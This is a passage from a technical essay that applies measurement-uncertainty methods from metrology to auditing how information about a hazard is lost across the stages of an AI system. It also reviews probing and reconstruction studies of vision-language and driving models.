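| Encoder | 40 | 0.95 | 0.03 (10%) | 0.145 (16%) |
| Policy | 80 | 0.90 | 0.05 (17%) | 0.183 (21%) |
| Log | 200 | 0.75 | 0.15 (50%) | 0.342 (39%) |
| Monitor | 240 | 0.70 | 0.05 (17%) | 0.070 (8%) |
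| Total | | | 0.30 | 0.881 |

Writing the log causes the largest loss in either unit, but it accounts for half of the loss in accuracy and only 39% of the loss in bits. As with the row of flipping stages, errors remove fewer bits once a signal is already poor. A drop in accuracy from 1.00 to 0.98 removes 0.141 bits, twice as much as a drop from 0.75 to 0.70.

Whether the policy or the monitor looks worse depends on the unit. Each loses 0.05 in accuracy, but the policy loses more than twice as many bits as the monitor. The monitor looks worse by the multiplier, which is the factor by which a stage shrinks the distance between the hazardous and safe distributions. The monitor keeps 80% of that distance and the policy keeps 89%. For a robot that must either brake or drive on, accuracy is probably the best unit for setting limits, because it counts wrong decisions. Also reporting the bits and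 the multipliers makes it harder for anyone to pick the most convenient ranking.

The budget suggests repairing the log first, but the gain would depend on how errors combine across stages, which the budget doesn't show. If every stage flips readings at random, a perfect log would raise the verdict's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82, because some of the log's flips currently undo earlier errors. If each stage spoils new cases and leaves earlier errors alone, accuracy would rise to 0.85. Comparing the recorded readings of each case across all stages can show which pattern is closer to the truth.

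### The uncertainty of each loss

Suppose the auditor had tested the encoder and the policy on separate sets of 800 cases. With symmetric errors, a balanced accuracy p measured on n cases split equally has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and for two separate sets the variances add:

u² = (0.95 × 0.05)/800 + (0.90 × 0.10)/800

The standard error of the policy's loss would then be about 0.013, or about a quarter of the 0.05 loss.

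With shared cases, the auditor can compare the two readings of each case. Let b be the share of cases that are right before the stage and wrong after it, and c the share that are wrong before and right after. The loss is b − c, and its variance is

u² = [b + c − (b − c)²]/n

If the errors are nested, every case that is wrong at the encoder's output stays wrong in the policy's state, so c is 0, b is 0.05, and the standard error is about 0.008. To get the same standard error with separate sets, the auditor would need about 2,300 cases for each stage.

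The gain from sharing cases depends on how much the errors at the two points overlap. If 7% of cases go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the loss is still 0.05 but its standard error is 0.010. If the errors are unrelated, sharing cases doesn't reduce the standard error, which is again 0.013. Treating forty encounters as 800 independent cases does far more harm, because with only forty the standard error would be about 0.034 even for nested errors.

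Wrong reference labels add another term. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 of the labels by a better method and finds four mistakes. The estimated error rate w is 2%, with a standard error u(w) of about one percentage point. Random label errors shrink the difference between two measured scores by the factor 1 − 2w, here 0.96, so the auditor divides each measured loss by 0.96. The uncertainty in w adds about 2L/(1 − 2w) × u(w) to the uncertainty in a loss L. For the policy, this contribution is only 0.001.

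The sensor's row is different. Its loss is the gap between a score that the auditor measured and the scene's score of 1.00, which nobody measured, so the label errors do not cancel. Before correction, a sensor with a true accuracy of 0.98 would score 0.961 against these labels, and its loss would appear to be 0.039, almost double the real figure. With the scores in the budget above taken as already corrected, and the errors as nested, the uncertainties are:

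| Stage | Loss in accuracy | Uncertainty from sampling | Uncertainty from labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Encoder | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Policy | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Log | 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Monitor | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Rechecking more labels would therefore help with the sensor but hardly at all with the other stages. For those, the auditor should spend the money on more encounters.

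Software can already make this kind of correction for evaluations that use a language model as the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a program that uses human labels on a random sample of the items to correct the means, confidence intervals and differences between systems for the judge's bias. The correction in the table above relies on a stronger assumption, that label errors occur at random. If the laser survey mostly fails on the same dark corners as the camera, the label errors will coincide with the sensor's errors, and the sensor's loss will look too small.

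The decoder adds further uncertainty, because retraining it from another random start would give somewhat different readings. Metrologists have the same problem when they replace a formula with a trained model, because their uncertainty guide assumes that the formula itself adds negligible uncertainty. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, test this assumption by calibrating the model as if it were an instrument. They feed it 30 sets of inputs for each of a range of known values, correct any bias, and use the spread of the predictions as the model uncertainty. In a trial on an electrical circuit, a network trained on 5,000 examples gave a resistance incompatible with the standard circuit formula, while one trained on 490,000 examples agreed with the formula.

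When the model term stays too large to ignore, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) use a nested simulation, described in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*. They draw many random sets of inputs, run each through the model, use the calibration to draw further values around each output, and pool the results. With this method, the standard uncertainty rose from 1.5 to 1.7 MW for a power plant's output of 451 MW, and from 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points for a battery's charge.

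The model term for the power plant, about 0.6 MW, seems too small for judging a single prediction, since the network's root-mean-square error was 4.7 MW. Noise in the inputs may explain some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the 2025 procedure uses the uncertainty of the mean of 30 predictions, which is about 5.5 times smaller than the spread of the individual ones. Both papers deal only with models that output a number. For a yes-or-no decoder, an auditor could retrain it several times and enter the spread of the resulting losses as an extra column in the table.

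### Deciding whether a stage passes

Suppose the warehouse's operator lets no stage lose more than 0.06 in accuracy. The policy's measured loss is 0.05. Whether the policy passes depends on how the operator treats the uncertainty in that measurement, which a decision rule documents. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule by themselves. The 0.06 limit alone would be such a criterion.

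JCGM published guidance on these decisions in 2012. It starts from the probability that the true value meets the requirement, given the measurement. In one example, a sample of motor oil has a measured viscosity of 13.6 mm²/s, within the limits of 12.5 and 16.3. But the standard uncertainty is 1.8, so the probability that the sample conforms is only 66%. For the policy, assuming normally distributed errors, the probability is about 89%. With separate test sets, it would have been 78%.

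Under simple acceptance, a stage passes if its measured loss is within the limit, so the policy passes. Close to the limit, this rule can be wrong up to half the time, so people who use it often cap the uncertainty as well. JCGM gives an example from legal metrology in which twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the permitted error. For the robot, that cap is 0.02. The audit on shared cases has an uncertainty of 0.016, which is within the cap, while separate sets would give 0.026, which exceeds it.

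Guarded acceptance moves the pass mark inside the limit. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the policy needs a measured loss of 0.044 or less to pass, so it fails at 0.05. The chance of wrongly passing a stage with any given measured result is then at most 2.3%. However, good stages fail more often, and a policy with a true loss of 0.044 would fail half the time. The auditor can narrow the band by testing more cases. If the measured loss stayed at 0.05, the policy would pass with a little over 2,000 shared encounters.

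Guarded rejection puts the band on the other side of the limit, for use when a wrong rejection is the more serious mistake. In JCGM's example, police with a radar accurate to 2% issue speeding tickets in a 100 km/h zone only from 107 km/h, to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. An operator who wanted to claim damages from the policy's supplier might need this rule. Guarded acceptance is the sensible choice for deciding whether a robot may drive among people, because wrongly passing a bad stage can injure someone, while wrongly failing a good one leads to some extra testing. The log, at 0.15 ± 0.014, fails under all three rules, so judging it requires no more data.

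The operator needs an end-to-end limit as well as a limit for each stage. Five stages that each lose exactly 0.06 would all pass under simple acceptance, yet the verdict would be right only 70% of the time, no better than in the invented robot. The 2.3% applies to one decision, so if all five stages sat exactly at the pass mark and their measurement errors were independent, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be about 11%. The 2012 guidance covers a single numerical property with one or two limits, though JCGM expects the ideas to extend to several properties. According to JCGM's January 2026 minutes, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation plans to publish a revised guide to decision rules for laboratories by the end of the year.

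When a stage changes, the auditor has to remeasure it and every stage after it. If the developers add "person" and "pallet" to the log's vocabulary, the old recordings up to the policy are still valid, and only the log and the monitor need new scores. If they change the encoder, then the encoder, policy, log and monitor all need new scores. In live driving, updating the policy can change even the camera's loss, because the camera gets different views when the robot takes corners differently. New lamps or uniforms also count as changes, even if the software stays the same. Keeping some encounters in reserve also helps, because developers who tune the system against the same 800 cases will eventually fit it to them.

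### Where the comparison with metrology fails

If a balance reads 1.2 mg too high, its user can correct each reading by subtracting 1.2 mg. An auditor can't correct individual entries this way in a log that uses the same words for a person and a pallet, but can still correct the totals if the error rate is known. Suppose the robot's monitor is wrong in 30% of both hazardous and safe runs, and raises an alarm in 34% of a month's runs. The true share h of hazardous runs satisfies 0.7h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.34, so it is 10%. That is useful for planning, but the auditor can't work out which runs were hazardous.

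Unlike the variances in an uncertainty budget, losses add up to the total even when the stages are not independent, but the uncertainties in those losses can't be combined as if they were independent. If the auditor overestimates the score at the encoder's output, the encoder's loss comes out too small and the policy's too large. With separate test sets, the errors in those two losses have a correlation of about −0.5. Adding the variances of all five losses would then give an uncertainty of 0.034 for the total loss, but the correct figure is 0.016. An auditor can avoid this problem by resampling whole cases, keeping each case's readings from every stage together.

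The stages also tend to fail on the same difficult scenes, so their failures are correlated. If two components each lose the hazard in 5% of cases, together they may lose it in anywhere from 5% to 10% of cases. An auditor therefore cannot build a reliable loss budget from suppliers' data sheets, even if every figure in them is correct.

Neural networks can also violate the law of propagation's assumption that effects are linear. As the light dims, a network's output may not change until, at some level, the worker disappears from it. A sensitivity coefficient measured in good light would then be zero, which is correct for good light but badly misleading for dim light.

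ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), the amendment on nonlinear models, is the uncertainty guide's first in thirty years, according to slides by Bich and Pennecchi (2025). It fills a gap in the main text, which did not mention that a curved f also shifts the result itself. For independent, normally distributed inputs, JCGM's draft of July 2025 gives the most important correction as

y = f(x₁, …, x_N) + ½ [(∂²f/∂x₁²) u²(x₁) + … + (∂²f/∂x_N²) u²(x_N)]

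In *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, Bich (2025) discusses measuring the height of a column of liquid. If the measuring device leans slightly in any direction, the reading is too long, so the errors do not average out. For a 500 mm column and an angle uncertain by 0.02 radians, the correction is −0.1 mm.

The formula for bits is also curved. For n cases with symmetric errors, the correction is 1/(2n ln 2), whatever the error rate. With 800 cases this is 0.0009 bits, which is negligible next to the log's loss of 0.342 bits and its sampling uncertainty of about 0.028. With 50 cases it is 0.014 bits, and whether to add or subtract it is open to dispute. The amendment adds it, because it averages over the true values that are compatible with the data. A statistician thinking about repeated samples would subtract it, because information calculated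 from a finite sample is too high on average. The term cancels in a loss between two measured points, where it appears twice, but not in the sensor's row, where the scene's value is not a measurement.

The most basic difference may be that a stage loss depends on the mix of inputs, while a 100 g standard has the same mass whatever the laboratory weighs next. The encoder's loss of 0.03 could be the average of 0.01 in the four-fifths of test scenes that were well lit and 0.11 in the fifth that were dim. On a night shift with only dim scenes, the loss would be 0.11, and the audit's figure of 0.03 ± 0.006 would be far too low even though it was calculated correctly. The auditor should therefore report losses separately for each input condition that matters, even though the separate figures are less precise. With 160 dim cases, the 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.025.

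In metrology, JCGM distinguishes the risk for one measured item from the risk across everything a factory makes. The second risk depends on how often the factory produces items close to the limit. For an AI developer, the items are successive software updates. If the developer trims every update until it barely passes, the same test will wrongly accept updates more often than if most passed easily.

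### Attempts so far

Researchers studied how errors pass through chains of AI components before the current interest in audits. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) simulated a pipeline in which a classifier flags vulnerable code, a second tool tries to fix it, and the classifier checks the result. If the classifier finds a share r of the security flaws (its recall) and the tool fixes a share f of those it receives, the pipeline fixes a share f × r of all flaws. In 115 publications on such classifiers, the reported recall ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. A repair tool with a nominal success rate of 50% could therefore fix between 3% and 50% of all flaws, depending on the classifier.

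They also applied the simulation to AIBugHunter, a tool whose developers had tested its two parts only separately. Its repair component had a success rate of 0.44, and the simulated rate for the whole tool ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. By the simulation's own logic, that range should be compared with 0.38, the product of 0.44 and the classifier's reported recall of 0.86. The formula cannot give a rate above 0.44, so the upper end presumably comes from random variation in the simulation.

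The range is very wide mostly because classifiers and datasets differ across the literature. Measuring one classifier's recall on 879 flaws, the number in the AIBugHunter study, would give a figure accurate to within a few percentage points for flaws of that kind. The simulation is a good argument for measuring each stage on one's own cases instead of using a published figure, but it is weaker evidence of how uncertain any particular pipeline is. It also assumes that the classifier's second result on an unrepaired flaw is independent of its first, which is doubtful when the same program processes nearly the same code.

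*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) is the published work closest to the audit in its use of metrology. Its framework treats a clinical system as a measuring chain that runs from patient data to a decision, with calibration points along the way. The system has four layers: fixed clinical rules, an AI assistant, a ladder of increasingly capable models for difficult cases, and human reviewers. Each layer has three metrics, and the whole system has four more. These metrics include the share of the assistant's context that is relevant to the clinical question, the share of escalated cases that needed a stronger model, and the share of AI outputs that reviewers change.

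Zabolotnii and colleagues present these metrics as a starting point for later testing and report no measurements. Data alone would not produce a loss budget, because the metrics are in different units and describe different things, so nobody can subtract one layer's figure from the next to find where a dangerous drug interaction went unnoticed. Some metrics are also ambiguous, since reviewers may change few outputs because the outputs are good or because the reviewers are tired. The framework also equates metrological traceability with being able to follow a result back to a documented source, which is traceability only in the record-keeping sense. The idea of regular recalibration on reference cases does carry over easily to a stagewise audit.

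TRACE, a design for robots in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), is also strong in record-keeping. The robot's software keeps the records needed to reconstruct each decision, which adds about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. In a simulation of 500 decision cycles in five scenarios, with no physical robot, 98.6% of the evidence was traceable and 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. Such records would make the fourth step of an audit much easier, but they do not show whether the evidence behind a decision still distinguished a person from a pallet.

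*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an unrelated software package with the same name, used for experiments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. Researchers use it to change one component of the software around the model at a time, run each version repeatedly and compare the agent's behaviour. This isolates the effect of a component, which a loss budget alone cannot do, but it does not measure how much information about a hazard each component passes on. NIST is developing automated checks that run inside an agent's workflow and add their findings to a machine-readable audit trail. The first checks test whether an agent's factual claims have support.

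None of these projects traces a single hazard variable from a sensor to a monitor's output with a reference and an uncertainty at every stage. Such an audit may exist in a company's files or a specialist journal, but we have not found one.

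## Experiments that read what each stage retains

In the invented budget, we assumed that an auditor can read the hazard variable from an encoder's output or a policy's internal state, but a learned stage may output hundreds of thousands of numbers for each image. Researchers examine such stages in three main ways. Probing tests for one chosen fact, while comparing neighbours and reconstructing the input cover everything the stage passes on.

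Most of these experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The encoder divides an image into small squares called patches and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The connector passes these vectors to a language model, which acts as the policy and writes the answer. Encoders and language models consist of many layers, which are processing steps that run in sequence, so researchers can examine the steps within a stage as well as its input and output.

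### Probes at successive layers

To probe for a person in the robot's path, an auditor runs labelled images through the model without changing it and saves the internal state after each layer. The auditor then trains a separate small classifier for each layer to predict the label from the saved state, and tests it on new images. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

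from the d numbers in the state and answers "person" if z is positive. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. A plot of accuracy against depth shows where the fact becomes easier or harder to read.

High accuracy on new images shows that the fact is present at that layer in a form a linear probe can use, but low accuracy shows only that this probe couldn't find the fact in its input. Probes rarely get the whole state, because storing every vector for every layer takes too much space. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of all patches, which removes any record of where each patch was. For questions about left and right, they also ran a version that averaged the two sides of the image separately. If a probe for a pedestrian's direction fails in the first version, the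 averaging may have removed the information, so a failure in the second is better evidence that the model itself didn't retain it.

Theodoridis and colleagues also find that a low probe score is more informative at the language model's last internal state. Only a linear step separates that state from the model's choice of the next word, so a fact that no linear probe can read there can't affect the answer.

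### How much of the score belongs to the probe

A probe learns from examples, so it may score well by learning the task itself, even when the model's state contains little more than the information needed to work out the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed at the control task only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

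| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's score on the real task by a tenth of a point and increased memorisation by more than twenty points. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, didn't reliably help.

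Memorisation can also distort comparisons between layers. A probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer may have scored better only because individual words were easier to recognise there. Memorisation can distort a loss budget in the same way. If people in the test data mostly appear in certain aisles, and the encoder's output makes aisles easy to recognise, the probe's score at the encoder will be too high and the policy's loss will look too large.

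An auditor could check for this by giving each aisle a random yes or no label and testing whether a probe trained on those labels can predict them for new images of the same aisles. All images of an aisle must share its label, because if each image got its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new images, however much it could memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy falls substantially when probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, therefore oversimplifies when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the fact. Low selectivity is a reason to look for shortcuts, but subtracting the control score doesn't give a corrected accuracy.

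Better test data is often the stronger protection against probes that rely on shortcuts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), a study of diagrams, found probes that predicted a node's colour almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour their patch contained, without locating the node. Adding diagrams without that node, labelled "not there", removed the shortcut. Theodoridis and colleagues used images that differed only in the fact of interest, and tested most of their probes in a simulated town absent from the training data.

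### Comparing nearest neighbours

The second method needs no labels. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, applied it to connectors. They took a collection of images and found each image's k nearest neighbours, the k other images with the closest vectors, first in the encoder's output and then in the connector's. The overlap ratio is

R = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

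If two of an image's three neighbours stay the same, R is 0.67.

The experiment covered three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using images from three question-answering datasets. In LLaVA and Idefics2, the connector changed about half of each image's 100 nearest neighbours, and no model kept more than 61.6%. The paper's headline figure of 40–60% of neighbours changed comes from these results. In Qwen2.5-VL, the connector changed nearly 90%. Two unrelated arrangements of 10,000 images would share about 1% of these neighbours, so even Qwen2.5-VL's connector, which kept just over 10%, preserved some structure.

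Li and colleagues then searched for photographs of the same bird species, using the vectors from before and after the connector. The share of searches with a correct match among the first five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. (The paper's text gives LLaVA's relative drop as 41%, but these figures give 21%.) For Qwen2.5-VL, whose connector rearranged the images most, the share rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model.

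A scene's nearest neighbours can change even when a stage loses no information. Suppose a stage describes each scene by two numbers. The first is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not, and the second is brightness. Scene A is (1, 0), B is (1, 0.3) and C is (0, 0.1), so A's nearest neighbour is B. If the next stage multiplies brightness by ten, A's nearest neighbour becomes C, which has no person in it. The overlap between A's nearest neighbours before and after that stage is zero, but a probe can read the first number as easily as before.

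High overlap can be equally misleading. If a stage outputs a thousand numbers and only one depends on the person, deleting that number will hardly change any neighbours. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Whisper, a speech recogniser. The study compared Whisper's internal states for the same sentences spoken in different styles, using a measure of geometric similarity that equals 1 for identical arrangements. Similarity stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer, yet linear probes told seven styles apart with accuracy rising from about 50% at the first layer to over 80% near the end.

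Neighbour comparison can show an auditor which stages heavily reorganise their input and are worth examining more closely, but it can't measure how much information a stage loses, which is what the loss budget records.

### Reconstructing the input

For the third method, Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the encoder's original vectors from the connector's output. The error for a patch is the squared distance between its original vector v and the prediction v̂:

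error = ‖v − v̂‖²

Calculating this for each patch gives a map of the image showing where detail is hard to recover.

If the reconstruction network can rebuild the input almost exactly on new images, the stage has kept nearly everything, including the hazard variable. A low average error is weaker evidence, because a distant worker may cover only two of several hundred patches, and losing those would barely change the average. A high error can mean that the stage discarded detail, which may or may not matter for safety, or that the reconstruction network wasn't good enough.

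In one example, LLaVA was asked to name the fifth number in a photograph and answered "18" instead of 8. Patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, LLaVA was less accurate when error was high in the patches relevant to the question, but slightly more accurate when error was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was less accurate when error was high in any part of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL, there was no clear relation between error and accuracy.

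Captions gave a similar result. On a standard scale of caption quality, LLaVA averaged 87 for the quarter of images with the lowest errors and 74 for the quarter with the highest, and Idefics2 averaged 66 and 41. But the correlations over individual images were weak, at −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, and zero for Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's claim that high-loss areas "reliably predict" where models struggle is too strong. Higher error predicted worse results on average in two of three models, which would not be enough to identify which answers are wrong.

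The size of the error also depends heavily on the reconstruction network. With the same LLaVA connector, a simple network gave an average error of 0.050 on the photographs, while a larger network, a transformer, gave 0.237. Li and colleagues used transformers for the other two models, so those models' errors of 0.80 and 1.07 on a common image collection are hard to compare with LLaVA's 0.09. If these are mean squared errors on vectors scaled to unit variance, as they seem to be, a network that always predicted the average vector would score about 1. In that case the reconstruction for Qwen2.5-VL failed, which would explain why its errors predicted nothing.

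Tests for particular facts have found much smaller losses at connectors. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared usable information before and after the connector in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and found that accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) used very simple images, such as two circles that may or may not overlap. The models often answered wrongly, although probes found most of the necessary information on both sides of the connector. At LLaVA's connector, neighbour comparison probably detects mostly rearrangement, with some loss of fine detail.

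### Facts that are present but unused

When a probe can read a fact and the model still gets it wrong, the fact is decodable but unused. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when the fact never reaches the last layer in readable form. A better encoder can help with a perceptual failure but may do nothing for a cognitive one. However, the probe has an advantage over the model because it has trained on hundreds of examples of one question with a fixed set of answers, while the model has to understand the question and put the answer into words.

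The studies of charts, diagrams and everyday photographs show how well the methods work on material where researchers know the exact answer. They don't directly concern safety.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) put 3,968 questions about scatter plots to LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. The models had to count the points, give a point's coordinates, find the distance between two points, pick out the highest or lowest point, or calculate a mean. InternVL3 got 69% right overall and the others about 55%. All three could count a single point, but none ever counted sixteen correctly.

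Probes on all three encoders predicted the points' coordinates with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of x and y absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was lower in the language models. It fell sharply and stayed low in LLaVA-OneVision but remained fairly high in InternVL3. In LLaMA-3.2, where the language model receives the image's vectors through special layers, accuracy jumped after the first of these layers and then rose slowly, without reaching the encoder's level.

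Tartaglini and colleagues then supplied the correct coordinates as text before the model began its reasoning. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, which means that much of their difficulty was in reading the coordinates from the image. Asking the models to list the coordinates themselves helped only a little or made the answers worse, because LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision got only about 20% of them right on crowded plots. InternVL3 already listed coordinates almost perfectly, and its results hardly changed.

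The result was different for questions about a plot as a whole, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated or which point is an outlier. Giving the models the correct coordinates made all of them worse on every such task, at every number of points from 16 to 128. A stage that limits one task may therefore not limit another, even with the same model and the same kind of image. Training on 100,000 extra examples raised accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points but left the best model at 86%, so a lack of training examples explained only part of the problem.

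Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handover from vision to language. The results from supplying the coordinates support this for two of the models on the simpler tasks. The probe results are weaker evidence, because the coordinates may still be in the language model in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Yoshida and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL 8B on diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows. The model identified an arrow's colour 81% of the time. It was right only 54% of the time about an arrow's direction and 56% about whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes, when guessing would give 50%. Linear probes could still read both the direction and the connection from the model's internal states. On flowcharts, the model scored exactly 50% on both questions, and the probes again did better.

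Their standard for successful probing was low, though, because they reported the best accuracy at any position in the image and counted anything above chance as a success. With 200 test diagrams, the score at a position that carries no information varies by about 3.5 percentage points by luck, and the best of 300 independent positions would reach about 60%. Neighbouring patches are not independent, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. For most properties, accuracy also rose sharply at the words in the question that named the node or arrow, which is more convincing evidence. For paths of several arrows, the probes were only slightly above chance, so it is less clear that the answer was present in the model.

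Several other studies have found the same gap. *CueClash* (2026) asked models to draw maps of the scenes in pictures, and in the two models it probed, the internal states contained far more accurate layouts than the maps did. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last few layers. When they gradually blurred the images, a substantial share of answers never changed and were still marked correct. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark while making little use of the visual detail in question.

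Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the image information that a language model stores and uses when processing later words. In LLaVA-OneVision, the score for marking out objects of a named class rose from 51.1 just after the connector to 54.6 at the best point inside the language model. The score for matching the same part of an object across two images rose from 36.9 to 46.1. In a loss budget, these gains would count as negative losses, which are possible for usable information. The original encoder, before it was trained as part of the combined model, scored 59.1 and 41.6 on the same tasks, so the combined training had made some facts harder to read.

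Scores for marking out objects peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. The information may have moved rather than been lost, because the states for the question's words may already have collected what they need from the image. An auditor should check those states before recording a loss. Some information was stored but never used. For a third of the questions about artistic style in one benchmark, Liu and colleagues found the right answer in the stored image information but not in the model's reply.

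### What an encoder adds

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures how much a model uses an image, whereas probes show what it could use. The method needs no probes or labels. The researchers run the model on the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled and with a plain grey image. Each time, they record the average penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next word or part of a word. The difference in penalty between the grey and real images is the image's total contribution. The difference between the shuffled and real images is the part that depends on how the image is arranged, including any legible text.

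They compared two versions of a small language model. One read the raw patches through a single linear step, and the other had a pretrained encoder called SigLIP 2. On images of documents, the penalties were as follows, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits):

| Version | Grey image | Shuffled image | Real image | Gain from arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.06 |
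| With encoder | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Shuffling the patches removes almost all of the encoder's advantage, so here the encoder mostly contributes the ability to read. The real image raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. Ge and colleagues trained an encoder with the same design but random initial weights for 8 billion tokens, and it brought no benefit in that time.

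The version without an encoder also shows that an overall score can be misleading. Its penalty on documents fell by 0.83 nats during training, but the image never accounted for more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement came from guessing the text better. The image's total contribution can also mislead, because a model that has learned to rely on images does worse without them, as the first column of the table shows.

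Large public models can learn to read without a separate encoder. On the same documents, three families of such models gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the arrangement, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. The test would be easy to adapt for safety. If a robot's policy predicts the correct braking decision as well from grey frames as from real ones, it isn't using the camera.

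### Pedestrians in driving models

The study by Theodoridis and colleagues directly concerns safety. They probed five small vision-language models that could run on a vehicle's own computer, including two versions of one model. Using a driving simulator, they made sets of images that differed in only one fact, such as whether a pedestrian was ahead, how many there were, or which way one was walking. They placed the person or object at distances between 5 and 50 metres and trained separate probes for each distance.

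In all the models, probes could tell with nearly perfect accuracy whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present from the middle or late layers of the encoder, and this information remained readable through to the end of the language model. A pedestrian's walking direction was much harder to read. At short range it was present only in the spatial arrangement of the patches, and in some cases linear probes couldn't find it at all. There were also cognitive failures, in which the probes succeeded but the model gave the wrong answer.

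Accuracy dropped quickly with distance, even for judging only whether something was present. At the simulator's resolution and field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 330 pixels high at 5 metres and 33 at 50 metres, before any downscaling by the model. An audit of a vehicle should therefore report losses separately by distance, among other conditions.

But the study does not yet measure safety. In the pedestrian scenes, the researchers avoided darkness and weather that would make people hard to see. They also had only 50 test images containing a pedestrian for each distance. Even if a probe found all 50 pedestrians, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6% at 95% confidence.

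### Resolution and compression

Information can also disappear before the encoder, when a system shrinks or compresses what its sensors record. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a driving network in simulated towns. When the researchers reduced the image to three quarters of its width and height, the vehicle ran significantly more red lights but didn't leave its lane noticeably more often. Traffic lights take up much less of the image than lane markings do. The success rate in the study's overall comparison didn't reflect the extra red-light violations, as it was 100% at both image sizes.

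*Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) studied remotely operated vehicles that send their sensor data over a 5G network. Stronger image compression reduced the accuracy of object detection, especially for pedestrians and motorcycles. Compressing data from lidar, which measures distances with a laser, by merging nearby points harmed detection more than image compression did, especially for pedestrians and traffic cones. An average over all object types would understate the loss for the people the vehicle most needs to detect.

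*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that lidar detection declined markedly only once the merged cells reached 0.5 cubic metres, so the losses don't grow steadily with compression. It also found that the video format H.265 harmed detection far more than H.264, another common format. Adding video to the lidar data reduced the damage from lidar compression by 3% to 19%.

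All three studies bear directly on safety, but none isolates the information lost at the sensor. They score the sensor together with the network that processes its data, and that network may do badly just because compressed images differ from the ones it was trained on. The drop in performance that remained after retraining the network on compressed images would be a better estimate of what compression destroys.

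### Tone of voice and background sounds

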